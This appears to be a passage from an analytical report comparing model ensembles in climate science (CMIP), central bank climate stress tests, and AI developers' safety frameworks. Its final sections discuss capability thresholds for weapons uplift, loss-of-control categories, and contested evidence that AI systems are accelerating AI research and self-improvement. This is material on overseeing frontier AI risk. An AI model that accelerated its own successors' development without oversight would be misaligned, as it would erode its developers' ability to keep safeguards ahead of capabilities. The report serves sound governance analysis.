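- **Processes.** Theory, satellite observations and detailed simulations give a value for each feedback, and the sum of the feedbacks gives the sensitivity.
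- **The historical record.** Scientists know roughly how much the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century, how much heat the ocean has absorbed and how strong the forcing was. The weak point is the cooling by aerosols, which nobody has measured well.
- **Past climates.** During the last ice age, for example, there was less carbon dioxide and more ice. Chemical traces in sediments and ice show about how much colder the planet was.

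None of these three kinds of evidence could determine sensitivity alone, but they have different weaknesses. Suppose that each makes a sensitivity of 5 °C one third as likely as 3 °C. If the three are independent, together they make it 1/27 as likely. This calculation, like an average of models, depends on independence, and the three are not fully independent because scientists use climate models to interpret all of them. Still, a mistake in interpreting ice-age sediments is unlikely to recur in satellite measurements of clouds. The IPCC judged that sensitivity is likely (a probability of at least 66 per cent) to lie between 2.5 and 4 °C.

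The IPCC then adjusted its projections to match. It averaged three studies that had weighted CMIP6 models by how well they agreed with observed warming, and combined the result with an emulator set to the assessed sensitivity. The adjusted warming by 2100 is 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario.

The adjusted projections covered only global temperature and sea level. Someone studying floods in one river basin needs daily rainfall there, which only the unadjusted models provided. In *Too Hot To Be True*, a talk for the impact project ISIMIP, Lange (2022) warned that, as a result, simulated damage appears earlier and grows larger than in studies based on CMIP5.

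Hausfather and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to drop every model whose transient climate response lies outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This response is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled in the 1pctCO2 run. Dropping these models reproduces the IPCC's global figures but discards 40 per cent of the models. The second is to keep all the models and compare them at the same level of global warming, as the IPCC did when it described a 2, 3 or 4 °C world. Researchers then need a separate estimate of when the planet will reach that level.

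A hot model can still be useful. It may simulate rainfall patterns well even if its sensitivity is wrong, and projections of drought in the American southwest, for instance, differ widely for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity. Carbon Brief puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at more than 5 per cent, so the high values cannot be ruled out, and someone planning for the worst case needs models that simulate such a world. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also defends high-sensitivity simulations as a way to study this "what if" case.

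### Weighting by performance and independence

Dropping models is a crude form of weighting, since each model counts fully or not at all. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, used a graded version. The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

Dᵢ is the distance between the model and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j. The sum runs over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine what counts as close.

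The numerator is larger for models that are closer to the observations. Brunner and colleagues set σ_D to 0.43, so a model at that distance from the observations has a numerator of 0.37, and a model twice as far away has one of 0.02. The denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. In the example with two copies of model H, the distance between H and each copy is zero, so each copy adds 1 to the sum and the denominator is 3. Models F and G are not closely similar to any other model, so their denominators are about 1. If all five models perform equally well, the three versions of H together count as much as F alone, and the weighted average returns to 3.0 °C.

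Brunner and colleagues measured the performance of 33 CMIP6 models by comparing them with two reconstructions of the weather from 1980 to 2014. Half of the score came from the temperature trend and half from the patterns and variability of temperature and air pressure. The best model received about four times an equal share of the weight. CanESM5 and HadGEM3-GC31-LL, the Canadian and British models with sensitivities above 5.5 °C, each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Under SSP5-8.5, weighting the models lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C and narrowed the likely range by 13 per cent.

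Nobody can yet check these weights against the climate of 2100, so Brunner and colleagues treated a CMIP5 model as the real world. They used its simulated past to weight the CMIP6 models, then checked the weighted projection against its simulated future. They repeated this with 27 CMIP5 models. Weighting usually improved the projection, but in about 15 per cent of cases it made the projection worse. In the worst case, the weighting favoured the cooler models, but the CMIP5 model went on to warm more than the unweighted average.

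This is a fair test of whether the method works when the truth resembles one of the models. It can't detect an error they all share, because the model standing in for reality has that error too.

### Emergent constraints

Another approach is to look for an emergent constraint, which is a relationship across the ensemble between something scientists can observe now and something they want to predict. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that CMIP6 models with a steeper temperature trend between 1970 and 2014 also tend to warm more later in the 21st century. For example, if models with a past trend of 0.2 °C per decade warmed by another 3 °C, and models with a trend of 0.3 °C per decade by another 4.5 °C, a line through the models would give 3.3 °C for an observed trend of 0.22 °C per decade.

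Many such relationships have not lasted. Schlund and others retested 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (2020) and found that most worked less well on CMIP6 models. Among thousands of observable quantities, some will correlate with sensitivity by chance across a few dozen models. Chance correlations are more likely when models are related, because twenty models from four families may provide little more than four independent data points.

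The temperature trend has a sound physical basis but is noisy. Brunner and colleagues found that it varies about as much between runs of a single model as between different models, and the real world has had only one run, so they did not rely on the trend alone.

The mismatch in the Pacific is a more serious problem. A cool eastern Pacific favours low clouds, which hold back warming. Wills and colleagues note that if the region eventually warms, as the models project, estimates of sensitivity based on recent decades will be too low. Any method that gives less weight to models that have warmed too fast since 1980 could produce the same error. The ice-age evidence against high sensitivity does not depend on recent trends, so it provides a separate check.

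### When agreement is evidence

Scientists often cite agreement between models as a reason to trust a projection, an argument the philosopher Wendy Parker examined in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). In one version, an answer that all the models give is probably right because at least one of them is probably right about the question. That premise needs support, and an ensemble of opportunity offers no assurance that it is true.

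Another version treats agreement as probabilistic evidence. Agreement supports a hypothesis only if models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis a 50 per cent chance, and the models have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on it if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. If they agree, the scientist should raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80 per cent. If shared code and simplifications would make the models agree 60 per cent of the time even when the hypothesis is false, the scientist should raise it only to about 57 per cent. Parker concluded that, for the ensembles of the time, nobody had shown that agreement alone justified much more confidence. She did not claim that the projections were wrong, and they may have other support.

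The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd bases her reply on that other support. Models that warm when carbon dioxide increases share a causal core, the trapping of heat, and scientists have tested the assumptions around it against many different observations. The models' agreement then indicates that this core, rather than any particular simplification, produces the warming. This argument works well for warming itself but less well for regional rainfall or the pattern of ocean warming, where the physics is less certain and the models' record is poorer.

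Jonah Schupbach, whose account Eric Winsberg applied to climate science in 2018, argues that a further model need not be fully independent to add evidence, provided it eliminates a rival explanation for the agreement. Suppose ten models all simulate drier subtropics, and a critic suspects that their coarse grids are to blame. A model with a much finer grid that gives the same result eliminates that explanation, even if it shares most of its code with the other ten. An eleventh coarse model would not, even if its code were written independently. This standard seems more useful than full independence, because modellers can use it to choose their next experiment. It also explains why the number of models that agree is a poor guide to confidence. If no available model can eliminate a rival explanation, such as a process missing from all of them, that explanation remains possible however many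 models agree.

### What CMIP does to research

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that CMIP has also affected which models scientists build. A group needs an up-to-date global coupled model to take part, so groups put more effort into these models and less into simpler ones, which are often better for understanding a single process. Each new phase of CMIP sets a deadline that reinforces this pattern.

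They also looked at how researchers used the results in 280 papers on CMIP5 published between 2012 and 2018 in six leading journals. Of these, 98 tried to explain the models' behaviour, but none examined the simplified rules inside the models. The analysts worked from correlations in the output. Most people who use the open data did not help build the models and do not know their weaknesses, and their findings seldom reach the people who could fix those weaknesses.

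The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that the parts of a climate model interact so strongly that nobody can judge one part separately, so models will go on disagreeing and policymakers should accept it. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. Scientists who know one model well do learn why it behaves as it does, by changing its settings, simplifying it or comparing a part of it with a detailed simulation. This takes years for a single model, and someone who only downloads the output of thirty models cannot do it.

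In CMIP's defence, designing experiments, preparing inputs and setting formats would be slow and expensive for a laboratory working alone. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues accept that sharing this work has made research more efficient and that CMIP turned isolated laboratories into a network, but they question whether it has directed research at the right problems. The criticism that CMIP treats models as black boxes also needs some qualification. Zelinka and colleagues worked mainly from model output, yet modellers could still tell from their findings about clouds which part of the models to examine.

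### What observations can reject

Most of these remedies depend on observations, which have faults of their own. Most of the papers in the survey that tested models against the past used reanalyses, which are reconstructions made by feeding measurements into a weather model. Where measurements are sparse, as for much of the water cycle, the reconstruction comes largely from that weather model and may share the climate models' errors. Modellers also tune their models to some of the same records that others later use to grade them, so a good match with those records is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

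A bad match with observations is more informative than a good one. Some of the most sensitive CMIP6 models warmed too much over the historical period, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly, in a climate very different from the one modellers normally tune to. Because of those failures, the IPCC had grounds to give these models less weight, whatever the other models showed. Observations can also be evidence against the whole ensemble. In the eastern Pacific and around Antarctica, the models largely agreed, and scientists discovered the problem only because ships, buoys and satellites had recorded something different.

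## When banks and insurers were given the same climate scenarios

In the early 2020s, several central banks gave commercial banks and insurers common climate scenarios and asked each firm to estimate its losses with its own risk models. These firms compete with each other and keep much of their data private, so they resemble AI developers more closely than climate modelling centres do. Three central bank reports describe these exercises: the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), the European Central Bank's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), and the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024).

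### From a climate scenario to a bad loan

A bank needs more than an emissions scenario to judge whether a cement maker will repay its loan. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that supply some of the missing information. The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* describes them as a common starting point for supervisors.

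The NGFS begins with an integrated assessment model, such as REMIND, which calculates the carbon price that would bring emissions down to a chosen level. This price stands for all the policies that make it more expensive to emit. A model of the world economy, NiGEM, then turns the carbon price and the damage from warming into national figures for output, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Supervisors add detail, as the Bank of England did when it supplied separate paths for 59 British industries. Its *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) included templates for the answers and a list matching each of the Bank's scenarios to an NGFS one.

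The last step belongs to the firms. For a loan, a bank usually calculates

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

If a mining company owes a bank £100 million, has a 2 per cent chance of default and would leave 40 per cent of the debt unpaid, the bank's expected loss is £0.8 million. A high carbon price might cut the company's profits and raise the chance of default to 6 per cent, which would triple the expected loss. Supervisors call this transition risk. Physical risk is the risk of damage from the weather. For example, a flood can lower the value of a house, so the bank recovers less if the owner stops paying the mortgage.

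Supervisors also changed the timing of the climate scenarios. The Bank of England wanted its No Additional Action scenario to include severe physical damage within 30 years, so the scenario reaches 3.3 °C of warming by 2050. CMIP7's High scenario reaches that level only in 2100. The ECB assumed that a drought and heatwave would strike Europe on 1 January 2022, so that banks could start from their end-of-year accounts.

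### Three exercises

| | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 7 banks and building societies, 11 insurers | 41 banks with loss projections | 6 banks |
| Scenarios | Early, late and no additional climate action, over 30 years | Three 30-year paths; a three-year jump in the carbon price; a flood; a drought and heatwave | Current policies and net zero by 2050, over 10 years; a hurricane; a disaster of each bank's choice |
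| What the supervisor fixed | Economic paths; loans and investments as at the end of 2020 | Economic paths and a common method; loans, except in the 30-year paths | Economic paths; severity of the disasters; loans as at the end of 2022 |
| What firms decided | Risk models, missing data, view of customers' plans | Credit models, emissions estimates, future lending in the 30-year paths | Credit models, missing economic variables, details of the storm |
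| Main result | Annual profits about 10–15 per cent lower on average | About €70 billion of losses in the short scenarios | Average chance of default higher under net zero than under current policies, by about 0.3 percentage points for companies and 1 point for commercial property |

In the Bank of England's Early Action scenario, the carbon price rises from about $30 a tonne in 2020 to just under $900 in 2050. In Late Action it stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs to more than $1,000, which causes a recession. Banks projected climate-related credit losses 30 per cent higher under Late Action. Banks tested by the ECB also expected lower losses from an orderly transition than from a delayed one.

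The ECB's exercise involved 104 banks, according to FIN.'s *ECB finds that banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), but only the more advanced ones had to project losses. The ECB let them change their lending in the 30-year scenarios, which made the results harder to interpret. In the scenario without new climate policy, banks projected half as much lending to power companies as in the orderly scenario, which partly explains why their losses in some high-emission industries were also lower. Someone who saw only those losses might conclude that unchecked warming was safer for banks.

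The Bank of England avoided this by freezing the balance sheets and asking separately how firms would respond. In a second round, it told them to assume that their competitors were doing the same. Banks that had planned to withdraw credit then recognised that some smaller borrowers might go bankrupt, because no other lender would step in. A bank's losses depend partly on what other banks do, whereas climate models don't affect each other's results in this way.

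In the American exercise, banks modelled different storms for the "common" hurricane. The Federal Reserve specified the region, the climate of 2050 and the severity, such as a loss with a 1 in 200 chance of being equalled or exceeded in a year, but each bank chose its storm's path, wind speed and rainfall. Some picked storms from thousands of simulations, while others shifted the tracks of past hurricanes over areas where they had many loans. One bank's methods differed so much that the Federal Reserve left its figures out of the averages for this part of the exercise.

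Giving every bank only the same storm would have made the estimates easier to compare, but it might have missed the places where a particular bank was most exposed. When banks chose their own disaster and region, the average chance of default on commercial property loans rose by about 2.6 percentage points in the most severe case, compared with 0.4 points in the hurricane scenario that all the banks shared.

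### Different estimates for the same borrower

Two banks can report different losses under the same scenario because they have lent to different customers. To rule this out, supervisors looked at companies that borrow from several banks. In Britain, these companies accounted for about a fifth of the banks' largest corporate exposures. The Bank of England found that the highest estimated loss rate for the same customer was, on average, around ten times the lowest. In the Early Action scenario, projected losses on shared customers would have been 2.3 times as large if every bank had used the highest estimate for each customer, and about a fifth as large if every bank had used the lowest.

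The banks' loss rates on all their corporate lending differed much less, typically by a factor of two. A bank that projects higher losses than other banks for one customer and lower losses for another can still have a similar overall loss rate, so overall rates can hide much of the disagreement, as they did for climate models that had similar sensitivities but simulated clouds differently.

American banks also disagreed widely. Their estimates of the effect on the chance of default differed by over one percentage point for more than 20 per cent of loans to shared borrowers, and by over five points for almost 6 per cent of these loans. The Federal Reserve measured these gaps using the year in which each loan was hit hardest, but they are still large compared with the average effect of 0.3 points.

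Banks disagreed partly because they held different views on whether a company would carry out its plan to cut emissions, and because some had made different types of loan to the same company. They also lacked some data. The ECB found that banks reported different emissions even for the same company, because they had filled the gaps by different methods or bought figures from different providers. Using the same carbon price does not make banks' estimates comparable when their emissions figures differ. At $100 a tonne, a company that emits one million tonnes a year pays $100 million, but a bank that believes it emits two million will calculate $200 million.

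Many firms also relied on risk models from outside vendors. American banks complained that they could not assess these models properly, because the vendors kept the workings secret and there was little historical data to test them on. British banks depended on a few vendors. Banks that buy the same model may agree because they share it, as climate models with shared code do, and such agreement is little evidence that their results are right.

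Some firms did not actually run the scenario they were given. Many of the British general insurers could not enter the prescribed physical conditions into their models, and those that came closer to doing so typically reported much higher losses. About 10 per cent of the ECB's banks left climate factors out of their credit projections and used only ordinary economic variables. Many others estimated almost the same chance of default in an orderly and a disorderly transition, even for industries whose output differed greatly between the two. Supervisors still included these banks because they wanted to assess the banks' capabilities, whereas a climate modelling group that ignored the prescribed carbon dioxide would be excluded from a comparison.

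### Giving every bank the same loans

One way to separate the effect of a firm's risk model from the effect of what it owns is to apply a single method to every firm's assets. The Bank of England did this with life insurers' investments. The range of losses narrowed, so some of the original spread must have come from the insurers' methods. The other way is to give every firm the same assets and let it use its own method.

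The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, had already done this for ordinary credit risk. Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk weights, which determine how much capital they must hold against each loan. In its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported the chance of default for the borrowers to which it had a real exposure. Banks whose approach allowed it also estimated the share of the loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted. In most cases the Committee told them to assume a standard unsecured loan, which removed the differences in loan type that later complicated the British comparison.

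The exercise had no climate scenario, but it shows the value of giving banks identical assets to assess. When the Committee compared the real portfolios of more than 100 banks, it attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to differences in the assets. If banks shared only a scenario, the effects of such differences would still be mixed up with those of different risk models. When banks assess identical loans, the remaining variation comes from their models, data and judgement, and from national rules.

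The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. They also estimated what share of a loan would be lost in a default, and for many governments the middle half of these estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. If one bank expected to lose 30 per cent of the loan and another 60 per cent, the second would need about twice as much capital for the same chance of default.

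To show what this meant for a whole bank, the Committee replaced each bank's risk weights with the median for the group. For example, a bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a capital ratio of 10 per cent. If 40 of those assets come from loans like those in the test, and the bank's risk weights for them are 20 per cent below the median, the 40 becomes 40/0.8 = 50. The total rises to 110, and the ratio falls to 9.1 per cent. In the exercise, 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10 per cent, but the extremes moved by up to two points. The calculation assumes that the tested borrowers are typical of the bank's other loans of the same kind, which may not be true.

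Officials visited 12 of the banks to look for causes. Several outliers had rated large companies using data on medium-sized ones, and others had adjusted their figures by judgement because large companies rarely default. The Basel Committee cautioned that an outlier is not necessarily wrong. Banks also have a motive to report low risk, since it reduces the capital they must hold. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* discusses a test of 30 banks on four hypothetical loan portfolios. It calls the idea that banks do not game their models "a dubious assumption at best", but adds that some divergence would be expected even without gaming.

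The Basel Committee extended the method to derivatives at the end of 2014, as described in its *Report on the variability of CCR risk-weighted assets*. Nineteen banks took part, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS publishes report on risk weighted assets for counterparty credit risk*. The three climate exercises had common scenarios but no common set of loans, so even the comparisons of shared borrowers left some differences in the assets.

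### Were the losses too low?

The ECB wrote that its €70 billion figure "significantly understates the actual risk". The scenarios contained no recession. In the three-year scenario, the EU economy still grew by 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent in the baseline. The banks' data and models were at an early stage, the ECB did not add its usual corrections, and the exercise covered only about a third of the banks' exposures. Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management* makes a similar point about the European and British exercises, which both left out trading assets. The Bank of England also left out the effects of mass migration and conflict. In the American exercise, most banks thought the two NGFS scenarios described orderly change and were not a real stress test.

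The Bank of England replied to part of this criticism in its report, saying that holding balance sheets fixed tends to overstate losses because firms could reduce lending to vulnerable customers over 30 years. It had also deliberately made the No Additional Action scenario severe. All three supervisors used the exercises mainly to learn and did not set capital requirements based on the results.

This reply is reasonable about the scenarios, but it doesn't address the concern about the firms' models. When the Bank's staff corrected for gaps in the modelling, projected corporate loan losses under No Additional Action rose by 40 per cent. Their estimates of life insurers' investment losses were around 50 per cent higher in two of the three scenarios, and the increase in British insurance losses could be up to four times what firms had projected. The last figure rests on deliberately cautious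 assumptions, so it shows how sensitive the results are rather than what the true loss would be, but all these corrections raised the estimated losses.

### Power, secrecy and the lack of a check

Modelling centres join CMIP voluntarily, whereas the ECB must by law test the banks it supervises and can require them to answer. It used this power to question them in three rounds, and in some cases made them change their inputs. The British exercise covered about 70 per cent of UK bank lending to households and businesses. Regulators can secure this kind of coverage by compelling banks to take part, but compulsion could not supply the missing data or give a bank a good climate risk model within a few months.

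The results are also much less open than CMIP's. CREFC's *Fed Summarizes Bank Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) notes that the Federal Reserve published averages and distributions without details about individual banks. The ECB gave each bank a private assessment that compared it with its peers. The Basel Committee's charts show each bank as an unnamed bar, coloured by region. An outsider can learn that two banks' estimates for one company differ tenfold, but only the supervisors have the data to trace the difference to its source, as Zelinka and colleagues did for two climate models and their clouds.

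Even supervisors had little to check the estimates against. The Federal Reserve made basic quality checks but did not verify the figures independently. Most of the participating banks used existing credit models, which assume that past relationships between the economy and defaults will continue. No bank has records of defaults at a carbon price of $900, or after widespread damage without insurance or government aid, so a supervisor that reruns a bank's figures only gets another model estimate. Climate modellers can at least test their models against evidence from the last ice age.

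The common scenarios have also lost some official support. The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, saying that the network's work had moved beyond the Fed's legal mandate. American banks can still use the scenarios because the NGFS publishes them, but their results would again be hard to compare without a supervisor to set the date, the loans and the form of the answers.

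## Why AI developers' risk findings cannot yet be compared

The banks at least received the same scenarios, whereas AI developers choose for themselves which risks to assess, how to test for them and which results would require action. They set out these choices in safety frameworks, which are company policies for finding and limiting severe risks. They publish test results when they release an AI system, and some also issue risk reports in which they judge how much risk remains.

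METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make an AI system dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If tests indicate that a system is close to a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards, for example by protecting the system better against theft or stopping it from answering dangerous requests.

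### One risk and three thresholds

Eleven of the twelve companies include biological weapons in their frameworks. The exception is Cohere, which concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Only six cover the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research. Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, and Naver and xAI have a category for loss of control. Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so its framework cannot be compared with Anthropic's on the automation of AI research.

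Companies that cover the same risk still define it differently. The table shows the thresholds for help with weapons that three of them had set by December 2025. Anthropic has since revised its policy. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All four CBRN types | Biological and chemical | All four CBRN types |
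| Attacker | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Help from the AI system | "Significantly" helps | "Meaningful" assistance | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| What the attacker achieves | Makes or obtains a weapon and deploys it | Creates a known threat | Causes harm in "reference scenarios" |
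| Comparison | None stated in the threshold | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI define the attacker by skill, while Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources. A rich group with no scientific training does not really fit any of the three descriptions, and a skilled biologist with little money seems to fit only Google DeepMind's.

An AI system might help science graduates make a known biological agent but not release it effectively. This could be enough to cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat. Anthropic's threshold also includes deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm (roughly, the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage), which might hardly change if attackers still could not spread the agent. The three companies could therefore publish different findings about the system even if they agreed on what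 it can do. Google DeepMind uses the term "reference scenarios", but for scenarios in its own framework, which other developers do not have to assess.

Uplift is the increase in the number of attackers, their chance of success or the effect of their attacks that access to an AI system brings. It also depends on what the system is compared with. Suppose an attacker had a 2 per cent chance of success with the tools of 2021, has 5 per cent with the AI systems already on the market and would have 6 per cent with a new one. The new system adds 4 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but 1 point compared with the existing AI systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If all companies did so, each could truthfully call its own contribution small while the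 total risk kept growing.

Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called "critical", but they define it differently. An AI system that made it much easier for low-skilled people to build a known weapon would reach Microsoft's critical level. OpenAI reserves the label for AI systems that help experts develop new and highly dangerous threats, or that can carry out the whole process without people.

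### Vague limits and few numbers

Differences in wording would matter less if companies also stated how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, call this a risk tolerance and want companies to express it as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its AI system contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It could then use a risk model to work out which test result corresponds to that limit, and how well its safeguards must work once an AI system reaches that result. Outsiders could compare companies' limits, much as climate scientists compare forcings in watts per square metre.

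Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

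These scores are a poor guide to which company is safer, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their finding about vague language is more useful here, because it applies whatever a company does in private. If a company promises to act "as appropriate", an outsider cannot tell which test result would make it act.

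Developers have reasons to avoid numbers. Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. A benchmark score is precise, but an AI system that answers 60 per cent of a set of biology questions correctly does not necessarily have a 60 per cent chance of causing harm. Converting the score into a probability of harm requires a risk model, and two companies with different risk models could draw different conclusions from the same score.

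### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies have safeguards against them. In autumn 2026, assessments of two leading developers differed widely on how much of this research AI systems were doing.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new AI system scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

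In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

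AI may be speeding up research at Anthropic but not at Google, as these findings suggest, but each company's progress was measured on its own index. Anthropic's is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The choice of benchmarks affects how steeply such an index rises, so similar progress could produce a steady line on one index and a steeper line on another.

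METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included AI systems from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's systems are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' systems.

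The result is the ratio of the current rate of progress to the earlier rate, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the current one. If an index now rises by 19 points a year and used to rise by 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rate was actually 13.6 points, the ratio is only 1.4.

The result also depends on which AI systems a company counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased systems raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A company that counted only its released systems might therefore find less acceleration than one that also counted unreleased ones.

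Even within Anthropic, different measures of the speed-up give very different numbers. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model in the analysis, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa, a METR researcher, was giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute. The speed-up in the AI systems' scores was about 1.9-fold. These figures can all be right, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

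A steady index does not prove that AI contributes little. If research problems are getting harder, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. A steeper index can also have causes other than AI, and METR thinks such causes probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. To separate the causes, an evaluator needs to see how a company uses its computing power, staff and AI systems.

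METR had unusually good access to such evidence. Over eleven weeks, its team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google assessed itself, and its report has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but no such section in its assessment of AI research. An outsider therefore has to compare a company's own finding with an evaluator's finding that is missing its main evidence.

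DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026), a Chinese news article of 30 November, reports in its headline that DeepMind's new head credits Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the remark referred to newer AI systems or to a looser definition of self-improvement.

### The same evidence on both sides of a threshold

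Small differences in measurement matter most near a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for research speed. A company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The difference between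 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given a confidence interval as wide as the one METR later published, yet it allowed Anthropic to report that the speed-up was still below a factor of two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July AI systems were low, but thought it plausible that the systems had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future AI systems and on its overall rate of progress.

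Anthropic's evidence also drew criticism in May, when METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had drawn on a survey of how staff used AI, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anyone comparing Anthropic's successive reports therefore has to allow for changes in the evidence as well as in the AI systems.

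### Tests that several parties have shared

Governments and companies have run some tests jointly. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI systems. They all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. In early 2025, a larger group tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, including their skill at cyberattacks and their tendency to leak sensitive information.

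Exercises in which several institutes test one AI system resemble the Basel Committee's test, in which banks assessed the same loans. Because the system is the same, any difference in the institutes' results must come from the testing or from chance.

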